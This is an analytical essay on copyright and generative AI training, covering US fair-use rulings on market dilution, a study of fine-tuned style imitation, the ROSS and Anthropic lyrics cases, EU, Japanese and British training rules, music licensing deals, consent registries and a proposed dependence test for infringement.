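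The comparison with schoolchildren is persuasive about what a model learns, because nobody owns the ability to write a clear paragraph or a tense chapter ending. It is less persuasive about copying, as is the comparison between Suno and a teenager who learns from the radio. Anthropic copied each selected book so many times that it called even estimating the number impractical. Alsup answered that readers may have to pay to get a book, but not each time they draw on it afterwards. On that view, a company that wants to train on a novel only has to buy one copy, and the novelist gets nothing if that copy is second-hand.

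### Chhabria's flood of books

Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because a class of children who learn to write well will produce some competing books over their lifetimes, while one person with a language model could generate countless books in a tiny fraction of the time. He considered market harm the most important of the four factors and thought Alsup had brushed it aside.

Chhabria described three ways in which an author might try to prove such harm. The first is to show that the model reproduces her book, so that readers can get it free, but Llama could not do this. The second is to argue that she lost the fee Meta should have paid her for permission to train on the book. Like Alsup, he rejected this argument as circular. Anyone who relies on fair use has not paid for a licence, so counting the missing fee as harm would weaken the defence in every case.

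That left market dilution, which Chhabria thought would often decide such cases in authors' favour. Someone who buys a machine-written romance novel instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other, even if the two books have no sentences in common. The argument is not circular, because the author loses sales of her book. A licence becomes relevant only if the company's defence fails and it wants to go on training.

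Meta, also relying on *Sega*, replied that competition from works that do not infringe is legitimate under the law. Chhabria distinguished the video game cases because those companies had copied programs to reach their functional parts, such as the code that lets a game run on a console. A language model learns from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how authors express themselves. He also contrasted Llama with Google's searchable database of scanned books, which, unlike Llama, would work just as well if the books were gibberish.

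This shows that Meta benefited from good writing, but the line between the two kinds of copying is less clear than Chhabria suggests. Although the order of words in one novel is expression, patterns that recur across thousands of novels are mostly grammar, convention and style. Meta could therefore argue, like Suno, that it copied protected material only to learn things that nobody owns.

Chhabria expected dilution to hurt some authors more than others, as the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, also records. He doubted that machine-written mysteries would take many readers from Agatha Christie, but thought they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He saw more danger for news articles, gardening books and ordinary romance or spy novels than for memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

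### What the authors did not prove

The authors suing Meta had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own request for judgment. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books, at least in the short term. Against this, the authors had a brief discussion by one of their experts, who cited reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Chhabria listed what this left open:

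1. whether Llama, as opposed to some other model, could write such books
2. whether those books competed with the plaintiffs' own, which included a memoir, short stories and a study of domestic violence
3. how many sales the plaintiffs had lost or would lose
4. how much smaller the loss would be if companies could not copy the plaintiffs' books

The last gap may be the hardest to fill, because one novelist's books are a tiny share of a model's training data, and a model trained without them would probably write romances about as well. Elsewhere in his opinion, Chhabria instead compared the model with one trained on no copyrighted books at all. That comparison makes harm much easier to show, and it fits the rule that a court should ask what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant did. But it would let an author rely on harm to which her own books had contributed almost nothing.

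Chhabria conceded that his ruling for Meta "may be in significant tension with reality". The ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued, and other writers can present the evidence those authors lacked.

### The Copyright Office's report

Six weeks earlier, in May 2025, the US Copyright Office had taken a position close to Chhabria's in the pre-publication version of *Generative AI Training*, the third part of its report on copyright and AI. The Office acknowledged that dilution was "uncharted territory", but it read the fourth factor's reference to the "effect" of a use as broad enough to include competition from works that copy nothing. Like Chhabria, it used romance novels as an example. It added that imitating a creator's style could damage her market even if no output resembled any particular work of hers.

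The Office was also more favourable to copyright owners than either judge was on licence fees. It would count lost fees where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. Its report does not bind the courts.

| Alleged harm to the author | Alsup | Chhabria | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces her book | Would make it a different case | Counts, but Llama could not do it | Counts |
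| She loses a fee for training | Does not count | Does not count | Counts if a licensing market exists or is likely |
| New works compete with hers without copying it | Does not count | Counts, but the authors had no evidence | Counts |

### A right in style or a price for copying

Suppose three companies each release a model that writes mysteries set in English villages. One trained its model on recent novels it copied without permission, another paid for licences, and the third used only books that are out of copyright. The models write equally well, and a living novelist loses the same number of readers to each. Under the theory of dilution, she has a claim against the company that copied without permission, but not against the other two or against a human rival who has read all her books and writes just like her.

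The dilution theory therefore gives her no right in her style and would not make any machine-written mystery unlawful. It affects what a company must pay for one way of learning that style, and Chhabria expected companies to pay for licences rather than stop training.

The price of a licence still depends on competition in style and genre, however. The better a model's mysteries replace existing ones, the stronger the novelists' case against whoever trained it. Novelists may also refuse to license their books. If every living mystery writer refused, companies would have to train on old books, and Chhabria assumed that the resulting models would be noticeably worse. The writers would then jointly control the best model for writing mysteries, a power that the copyright in a single mystery does not give. Companies that cannot afford thousands of licences would also have to use old books, even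 if every writer were willing to sell.

The dilution theory would also help different people than a right in style would. A right in style would be most valuable to an author whose manner readers recognise at once, but those readers are the least likely to accept a substitute. Someone who writes a gardening handbook stands to gain more from the dilution theory, even though a rival handbook may share nothing with hers except facts about roses. This is the theory's most awkward result, because copyright protects factual works less than fiction. Illustrators may be an exception. Someone who types Greg Rutkowski's name into an image generator wants his look and may not care who made the picture, so even an illustrator with a distinctive style could lose buyers to imitations.

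Chhabria and Alsup disagree about how the copying must cause the harm. For Chhabria, it is enough that copying the books made the model better at producing competing works. Alsup required the competing works themselves to take something that belongs to the author. The statute's wording fits Chhabria's reading, because it refers to the effect of the use on the market without saying that the effect must come through an infringing work. Alsup's reading fits better with the rest of copyright law, which lets anyone compete with an author by using her ideas, facts and style.

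### Expert writers against fine-tuned models

An experiment from 2025 is relevant to the missing evidence. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, compared writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at imitating 50 award-winning authors. The writers and the AI systems each produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of a named author, and 159 expert and lay readers judged pairs of passages without knowing where they came from.

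The researchers first gave the models only instructions and examples. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works and repeated the comparison. The results for expert readers appear below as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference, a higher number means readers favoured the machine, and a lower number means they favoured the human writer.

| What expert readers judged | Models with instructions only | ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author |
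|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

Lay readers had mixed views of the unmodified models' writing, but they too favoured the machine more after fine-tuning. The researchers attribute much of the change to the loss of telltale habits of machine prose, such as frequent clichés. The best detection software flagged 97% of the passages from unmodified models as machine-written, but only 3% of those produced after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, which the researchers estimate is 99.7% less than a professional writer would typically charge. This figure excludes the cost of turning the raw output into a publishable book.

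The experiment comes close to a comparison that the writers suing Meta never made, between a model fine-tuned on copies of an author's books and one that was not. Copying turned imitations that experts disliked into ones they preferred. But training on one writer's complete works is much more targeted than what Meta or Anthropic did, and the unmodified models, which had also learned from vast amounts of text, did badly with expert readers. The results are therefore stronger evidence against someone who fine-tunes a model on a single novelist than against a company that trains a general one. Chhabria suggested in a footnote that training a model specifically to produce competing works could be less transformative, so the person fine-tuning might also do worse under the first factor.

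The study measured which passages readers preferred, not what they bought, so a court would still need evidence about sales. Readers judged 450-word passages, which do not need a plot that holds together for 300 pages. They also did not see an author's name on a cover. The human writers were imitating someone else's style, which is not how most of them would choose to write. The tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may need less help to write a convincing imitation.

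### Headnotes and a rival search tool

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained an AI search tool for lawyers on headnotes from Westlaw. Westlaw is a competing database of legal materials owned by Thomson Reuters. Its editors write the headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each judicial opinion.

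In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that Westlaw's headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair, because ROSS had hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's.

The court stressed that the dispute did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in the generative cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Before the argument, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) had noted that the case also differed from the generative ones because headnotes involve relatively little creativity and ROSS competed more directly with Westlaw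 than a chatbot does with a novelist. Alsup had distinguished the trial court's ruling against ROSS for similar reasons, and thought a tool that read legal texts and wrote new legal prose would be a better comparison with Claude.

The decision still gives authors some help. ROSS's tool found judges' opinions, which nobody owns, and the court counted the competition against ROSS even though its product was not a new set of headnotes. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that only competing works containing the plaintiff's expression can matter. But ROSS wanted to replace the service for which Thomson Reuters wrote the headnotes, while a language model has many uses besides writing novels. The case also involved one rival product rather than a large number of small ones.

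Critics think the court should not have reached fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force for headnotes, since Westlaw's editors must state a point of law concisely, within 800 characters where possible, but it would not help a company that copied novels.

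### Song lyrics and shares of a royalty pool

The question of dilution is now before Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. In March 2025 Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop using the lyrics while the case continued. The publishers had said that the use was shrinking their licensing market, and Lee replied that they wanted her to define that market while the question of fair use "remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025).

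A year later the publishers asked Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training Claude and in its outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic made its own request in April, arguing that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

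The publishers' version of dilution depends on how streaming services pay. Suppose a service divides $100 million among copyright owners in proportion to plays, and one publisher's songs account for 10 million of a billion plays. The publisher receives $1 million. If AI-assisted songs add another 100 million plays and the total payment stays the same, the publisher's share falls to about $909,000, even though its songs are played as often as before. This loss would be easier to calculate than lost book sales. But new songs written by people would reduce the share in the same way, and Claude writes text and doesn't make recordings. The publishers would still have to show how many of the new songs used Claude's lyrics, and how much training on the publishers' lyrics had helped Claude write them.

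The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic that disputes the whole theory. It argues that the fourth factor covers only harm that flows from protected elements of a work. A rap version of a song's lyrics could therefore count as harm, but a new song that imitates the song's musical style could not. It also argues that a court should look at what Anthropic did, building a general tool for producing text, and ignore what other people later do with it.

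The argument about protected elements is the stronger of the two, because if courts counted harm from imitated style, an author could claim harm from competition she has no right to prevent. The argument about other people's uses goes too far. The judges who approved Google's book database considered what its users could read there, and Alsup gave weight to the filters that kept copied text from Claude's users.

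The Foundation compares AI to photography, which portrait painters feared would replace them. It says portrait painting instead revived, and painters gained a new source of income by selling reproductions. It wants Congress, not judges, to decide whether AI needs different rules. The history is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of ruin. It is less relevant to copying, because building a camera didn't require copying painters' portraits.

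The Foundation also warns that compulsory licensing would favour the largest companies. Many smaller developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of more than 9.5 petabytes of web data, and could not negotiate with everyone whose pages it contains. Chhabria had not been persuaded by the broader claim that licensing would halt the technology, reasoning that companies expecting billions or trillions of dollars in revenue could find a way to pay. That reasoning applies less well to a university laboratory or a start-up.

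The Copyright Alliance, which speaks for copyright owners, took the other side in a brief filed in autumn 2026 in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. It argues that training does not serve a transformative purpose and that, even if it did, this would not settle fair use. Robust markets for training licences already exist, it says, and harm to them counts. It also wants courts to weigh a company's knowing use of pirated copies heavily against the company. Alsup and Chhabria had split on that point too, with Alsup treating the pirated library as a separate use and Chhabria judging Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose.

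Judges Alsup and Chhabria excluded lost licensing fees because they regarded training as transformative. Evidence of licensing deals alone does not rebut that reasoning, since Alsup had assumed that a market could develop and Chhabria thought it irrelevant whether one did. If a court accepts the Alliance's argument that training is not transformative, the circularity objection becomes much weaker, and publishers can count the lost fees as harm without proving that AI works have taken any sales. Dilution matters most if courts continue to find training transformative.

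Lee gave mixed signals at the October 2026 hearings. On 21 October she appeared open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported that she did not rule that day. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that on 30 October she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. No decision on fair use had been reported by early December.

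Different rules apply to these categories. A complete set of lyrics copied from a publisher's song could directly replace the original. A mash-up of recognisable lines may need its own fair use defence. Entirely new lyrics in a songwriter's style need no defence, and they can count against Anthropic only if Lee accepts dilution. On 4 November, a judge dismissed a separate set of claims over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

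## Consent to training: opt-outs, licences and company rules

American courts decide case by case, under fair use, whether a company needed permission to train a model. Lawmakers elsewhere have settled much of the question by statute. The European Union lets companies copy published works for data analysis unless the owner objects, Japan lets them do so even if the owner objects, and Britain requires a licence for most commercial training. Record companies and AI developers have also begun to sign contracts, some of which cover a singer's voice or name, which copyright does not protect.

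An artist can give or refuse consent at several points. An illustrator who posts her pictures online might object when a company downloads them, when it trains a model on them, when a user types her name into a prompt, or when that user sells the result as a poster. Copyright helps her least with the prompt and the poster if they borrow only her style, though she may mind these most.

### An opt-out for Europe

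Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, by anyone with lawful access to it. Copyright owners can opt out by reserving their rights, which they must do in machine-readable form for online works. Legislators wrote this exception before image and music generators became popular, and owners have disputed whether it covers training such generators.

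The first generative AI case to reach the CJEU raised that question in an odd way. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a free news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini described a 25-metre-long pool and critics' objections, neither of which appeared in the article. Like Company sued under a right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles.

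On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and did not regard training as an "online use" of them. He still gave his view that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he also concluded that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading of the exception.

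Szpunar was stricter about answers that draw on articles retrieved from the web. A chatbot is allowed to repeat the facts in a news story. But its provider may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that paraphrasing does not guarantee safety, but that Szpunar doubted whether the dolphin summary met this test.

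The opinion does not bind the CJEU, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November. If the judges also find the training questions inadmissible, they may leave the main European dispute over training undecided.

### How well an opt-out works

If training is lawful unless the owner objects, owners need a practical way to object. The usual one is robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should stay away from. Its designers introduced it in 1994 as a guideline. Hutiri and colleagues point out that whoever runs the website controls the file. The illustrator can block crawlers on her own site, but not on a shop that sells her prints or a fan's blog that reposts them. She also cannot withdraw a picture from a model that has already been trained on it.

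Some crawlers ignore the file or pose as crawlers that face fewer restrictions. Hutiri and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large collection of images and text used for training. Some of these notices may not have been valid opt-outs, but the figure suggests that objecting often achieves little.

Objecting can also mean losing search traffic. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out a tension in Szpunar's reasoning. Szpunar thought publishers were in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. But he also acknowledged that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in search results. A small site that depends on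 search traffic can hardly threaten to block them, while Google can get the same news elsewhere. Schrepel's argument concerns news retrieval, but an illustrator whose clients find her through image search could face the same choice if one crawler served both search and AI.

Critics of stronger rights worry more about the burden of seeking permission. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, warned before the opinion that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy". According to CEPA, a policy institute, the European Parliament has been exploring whether to require AI developers to obtain licences for copyrighted works.

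### Japan's rule about enjoyment

Japan introduced the world's first copyright exception for data analysis in 2009 and later widened it. Ueno, in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, explains that Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act permits copying that is not meant to let anyone "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in a work. Copying ten thousand novels to count their adverbs meets this condition, because the copies are not made for anyone to read. The exception covers commercial companies, does not require lawful access and gives copyright owners no right to opt out.

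Japan's copyright exception for data analysis has two limits that matter for style. It does not apply if the copying is also meant to let people enjoy the work's expression, or if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. A government subcommittee, which included Ueno, interpreted both limits in March 2024 after receiving 24,938 public comments. It gave the example of someone who further trains an existing model to output the original expression in the new training data. That person needs permission because they want people to enjoy that expression.

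The subcommittee said that a few outputs resembling training works are ordinarily not enough to infer this purpose, but that such outputs may count as evidence of it if they occur "remarkably frequently". An earlier draft did not include the word "remarkably". Ueno had objected that companies might think they would lose the exception unless they prevented frequent resemblances.

Training aimed at one creator was especially controversial. Ueno imagines a model trained extensively on only Studio Ghibli's films or Akira Toriyama's manga, which then produces many pictures in the same style. Some commentators argue that this could damage the creator's future sales enough to fall outside the exception. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), the subcommittee's report treats style as an idea, so a picture that shares only a style does not infringe. The report adds, however,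 that whoever trained the model may still have had a purpose of enjoyment. Teaching material from AXIES, a Japanese academic association, likewise says Article 30-4 does not cover training on a particular creator's works to generate that creator's "creative expressions".

The distinction is therefore between training a model to draw like Toriyama and training it to reproduce his drawings. It is clear in principle, but a model trained on two hundred pages of one manga would learn both the artist's style and the heroes' faces. The user who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Hollie Mengert's illustrations could claim to have wanted only her style, and a judge would have to assess that claim from the outputs and the choice of training images.

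In August 2026 the Japanese government added a code for AI companies. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) reported that the code is not legally binding. Companies that accept it either follow its principles or explain why they do not. The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* asks them to:

- publish an outline of their models, training data and crawlers
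- say what they do about paywalls, robots.txt and pirate sites
- tell people preparing legal action whether the training data included a particular web address
- answer similar questions from users who find that a picture they generated resembles one online

The request about robots.txt adds a weak form of opt-out, which Article 30-4 lacks. The right to ask questions could help an illustrator who suspects that a company used her website but cannot prove it. However, she has to supply the address, and the company need only check information it can easily access. It may also withhold trade secrets. The Cabinet Office will publish a list of companies that accept the code but will not review what they submit.

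### Britain and the four defaults

Britain's exception for text and data analysis dates from 2014 and covers only non-commercial research. A company that copies pictures in Britain to train a commercial generator therefore generally needs a licence. It can avoid the rule by training abroad, as Getty found when it sued Stability AI. In December 2024 the government said it preferred a European-style opt-out. Musicians, authors and artists campaigned against the plan, and ministers backed away from it.

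| Place | Commercial training on protected works | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Generally lawful, on Szpunar's reading | Opt out in machine-readable form |
| Japan | Lawful unless someone means people to enjoy the works, or the harm is unreasonable | No right to opt out |
| United Kingdom | Requires a licence if the copying happens there | Refuse a licence |
| United States | Depends on fair use | Sue, and hope the defence fails |

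None of these defaults gives an artist a right over her style. Even in Britain, a developer who licensed a thousand pictures from her competitors could sell images that happened to look like hers.

### Licences for music generators

The record companies' lawsuits have led to some licences. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two announced a licensed service for 2026. Warner settled with Udio and then with Suno that November. None of the companies published the sums involved.

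Udio said that artists who chose to take part would earn money both from training and from what users made. It also planned a closed service, in which users could play and share their songs but not take them elsewhere. This restriction matters to Universal because a song that never leaves Udio cannot compete with Universal's records on Spotify. Copyright alone would not impose it on a new song that copies nobody.

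Warner announced that its artists and songwriters would decide whether and how Suno's users could use their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. That list does not include style, so a user can still ask for a slow ballad with whispered vocals and a sparse piano even if a singer has kept her voice out of other people's songs. If Warner owns her recordings, her contract with Warner determines whether the model may be trained on them, and the promise about voices does not necessarily let her refuse.

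Besides the labels' agreement, a developer needs a licence for the composition, which has its own copyright. If four people wrote a song and each has a different publisher, the developer may have to deal with the label and all four publishers. Collecting societies can reduce this work by licensing many composers' songs together. In 2024 GEMA, which later won its case against Suno, proposed that music generators pay 30% of their net revenue, plus a share of later income from the music they produce. A composer who belongs to such a society gets paid without negotiating, but has less say over which companies use her songs.

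### Certified data and blocked names

Customers who care about consent cannot tell from a song or picture how a company trained the model that made it. Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024 by the composer Ed Newton-Rex, certifies models whose developers own their training data, have permission to use it or took it from the public domain. It does not accept fair use as a substitute for permission.

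Such a certificate can confirm that a label licensed a singer's recordings without showing that the singer agreed. It also doesn't rule out imitation, since a model trained only on licensed work can imitate an artist who licensed nothing if that artist's competitors all licensed theirs. Synthetic data makes checking harder. Hutiri and colleagues note that once a developer trains a new model on an older model's output, nobody can trace the artists whose work made that output possible.

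Companies can also restrict which requests they fulfil. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and many people posted family photographs, film scenes and memes redrawn to look like Studio Ghibli's films. OpenAI said at the time that it blocked requests for the style of individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles".

Copyright doesn't explain why a rule would forbid imitating a living artist's style but allow imitating a studio's, because it protects neither style as such. A better reason might be that imitating one painter threatens that person's income, whereas many animators create a studio's look. But this reason fits Studio Ghibli poorly, because many people identify its style with its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive. A user could therefore get much of what the rule forbade by naming the studio instead of him.

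A block on names is also easy to evade. A user can ask for soft watercolour skies, rounded faces and lush summer grass without mentioning Ghibli. The block still has some effect because a name is a quick and reliable way to get a style, as Greg Rutkowski's popularity in prompts showed. It stops the company from trading on an artist's reputation, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from the artist's pictures.

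### Asking permission at each request

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI want to move much of the decision about consent from training to the moment of use. They argue that consent to training forces an artist to either accept every future use of a model or give up the income from all of them. Under their plan, a generator would not draw on a named artist's work, voice or style without agreement from the artist, who could also attach conditions.

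They illustrate this with the singer Grimes, who in 2023 invited people to release songs using an AI version of her voice in return for half the royalties. Suppose a user asks for Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. The process would run as follows:

1. One program reads the request and identifies two specific references, the song and the singer.
2. Another program looks both up in a consent registry.
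3. The registry has no entry for the song, which counts as a refusal. It shows that Grimes allows her voice only with a user's own material.
4. The system declines, and suggests that the user upload an original song instead.

If the user did so, the system would record the use and Grimes could receive a payment. She could also change her terms later or withdraw, which she could not do after consenting to training. The registry could cover a style too, because the service would require the artist's permission whether or not copyright law did.

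The plan distinguishes specific references such as "Studio Ghibli" from generic ones such as "anime". This avoids giving anyone control over a whole genre, but it encourages users to replace a name with a description. If the system then tries to recognise Ghibli from the description, it needs a rule for when watercolour skies and rounded faces indicate Ghibli rather than anime in general. Learned Hand thought nobody could fix that kind of boundary. The researchers concede that they have not established how accurate such checks would be, and that users may try to trick them.

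They also acknowledge disputes over who may consent. Studio Ghibli, Miyazaki and the animators might each give a different answer. Paying artists by request would favour famous ones, because users ask for names they know. The system also works only where a company controls the generator, because someone who runs Stable Diffusion on a home computer need not consult any registry.

### Why ask when the law does not require it

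The strongest reason to ask artists for consent is their livelihood. They supply the training material for generators that replace some of their work, and under an exception like Japan's they may receive nothing for it. A fee would let them share in the product's success. This reason supports payment, but payment does not always require consent, since a compulsory licence could pay artists a fixed rate without letting them refuse. According to Schrepel, Szpunar suggested that a tariff might be preferable where negotiating individual licences costs too much.

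Artists who want control need a different argument. An illustrator of children's books may not want her style used in gambling advertisements, whatever the fee. Many artists also want credit. Both wishes are reasonable, but credit is technically hard to provide when a picture draws on millions of others. Hutiri and colleagues' proposal tracks only the names a user mentions, so an obscure painter whose work shaped the result would go uncredited.

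Opponents reply, as Judge Alsup did about books, that people learn from one another's work without permission. But a person who learns from a novel usually enjoys it too, and has often paid for it, while Japanese law exempts machine training because nobody enjoys the novel in the process. The comparison with human learning is a stronger argument against a rule on style prompts than against a fee for training, since a human illustrator may accept a commission to paint in someone else's manner.

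Another reply is that licences favour large catalogues. If a developer pays $10 million for ten million pictures, a stock agency with two million of them receives $2 million and an illustrator with 400 receives $400. The developer would rather sign one contract with the agency than 5,000 with illustrators like her for the same number of pictures. Project DISCO, a technology industry site, shares the Electronic Frontier Foundation's worry about small AI firms. Collective licences would reduce both problems but would do little to raise the illustrator's $400.

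Whether consent requirements would turn style into property depends on what they cover. A licence to copy pictures for training leaves every painter free to imitate them. A company that blocks an artist's name restricts only its own customers. But a law requiring every generator to refuse unlicensed styles would give artists an enforceable claim over styles that copyright leaves open, and they would probably soon ask why human imitators should be exempt.

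### A test based on dependence

In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) propose judging infringement by whether an output relies on a work rather than whether it resembles that work. Under their test, an output infringes a work if the generator could not have produced the output without that work in its training data. They intend the test to supplement existing copyright rules.

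In their notation, C is the collection of training works and g(C) is everything the generator can make from it. An output x infringes a work c if x is in g(C) but not in g(C without c). The permissible outputs are those the generator could still make no matter which single work was removed from C.

Suppose that novels differ only in how sparse their prose is, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the generator can produce any style between those of two existing novels. It has trained on four novels, which score 0, 2, 7 and 10.

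| Novel removed | What the generator can still make |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 10 |
| 2 | 0 to 10 |
| 7 | 0 to 10 |
| 10 | 0 to 7 |

Only outputs from 2 to 7 survive every removal, so half the range is permissible. An output at 8.5 infringes the novel at 10, even if the two share no sentences, because nothing else in the collection is as sparse.

Liang and Lu's main theorem is that, as the collection grows, the permissible share of outputs approaches 100% with probability one if very unusual works are rare enough and appear in every direction (a condition they call uniform light tails). They also assume that authors produce works at random, that the generator can blend any two outputs, and that slightly contracting the collection only slightly shrinks what the generator can make. Every work near the edge eventually has close neighbours, so no single work remains essential. In the example, adding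 novels at 0.5 and 9.5 raises the permissible share from 50% to 90%.

If authors keep producing extreme novelties, the heavy-tailed case, the permissible share need not approach 100%. Suppose a novel at 100 is added to the original four. The generator can now make anything from 0 to 100, but only outputs from 2 to 10 could still be made if any one novel were removed, so the permissible share falls to 8%. Liang and Lu suggest that avant-garde art may work like this, and that genre fiction may be closer to the light-tailed case.

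The theorem would disappoint many people who want protection from AI. Judge Chhabria thought ordinary romance and spy novels were especially exposed to competition from machines, but under this test their authors would have the weakest claims because so many similar books exist. Imitations would weaken a claim further. If someone publishes a machine-written novel at 9 and it joins the collection, the novelist at 10 loses her claim to everything between 7 and 9.

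The test also permits some plain copying. A word-for-word duplicate of the novel at 7 is permissible because the generator could in theory produce it by blending the novels at 2 and 10. Real novels vary along far more than one dimension, so an exact match by blending is much less likely, but a second copy of the same book in the training data would also make the duplicate permissible. Liang and Lu accept that close resemblance can be permissible, which is one reason a court would still need the substantial similarity test.

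For style, the more relevant version removes an artist's whole body of work at once. If one author wrote the novels at both 7 and 10, removing them separately shows that she is essential only to outputs above 7. Removing them together leaves only the range from 0 to 2, so she could claim everything above 2. Liang and Lu point out that artists who sue as a group can likewise claim more than the sum of their individual claims. Removing works together fits the intuition that a style exists across many works, but the size of the claim then depends on how people group them.

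Applying the test to a real model would require retraining it without the disputed works, which is usually too expensive. Liang and Lu suggest approximating the result with techniques that remove the influence of particular data from a model, or checking whether models trained without an artist's work can produce similar outputs. Either method could provide evidence of where a likeness came from. As a rule of liability, though, the test would prohibit much more than copyright ever has. Liang and Lu note that their model could describe human creativity equally well. Under the test, a painter who could not have arrived at Cubism without seeing a particular Picasso would infringe it with every Cubist picture she made.
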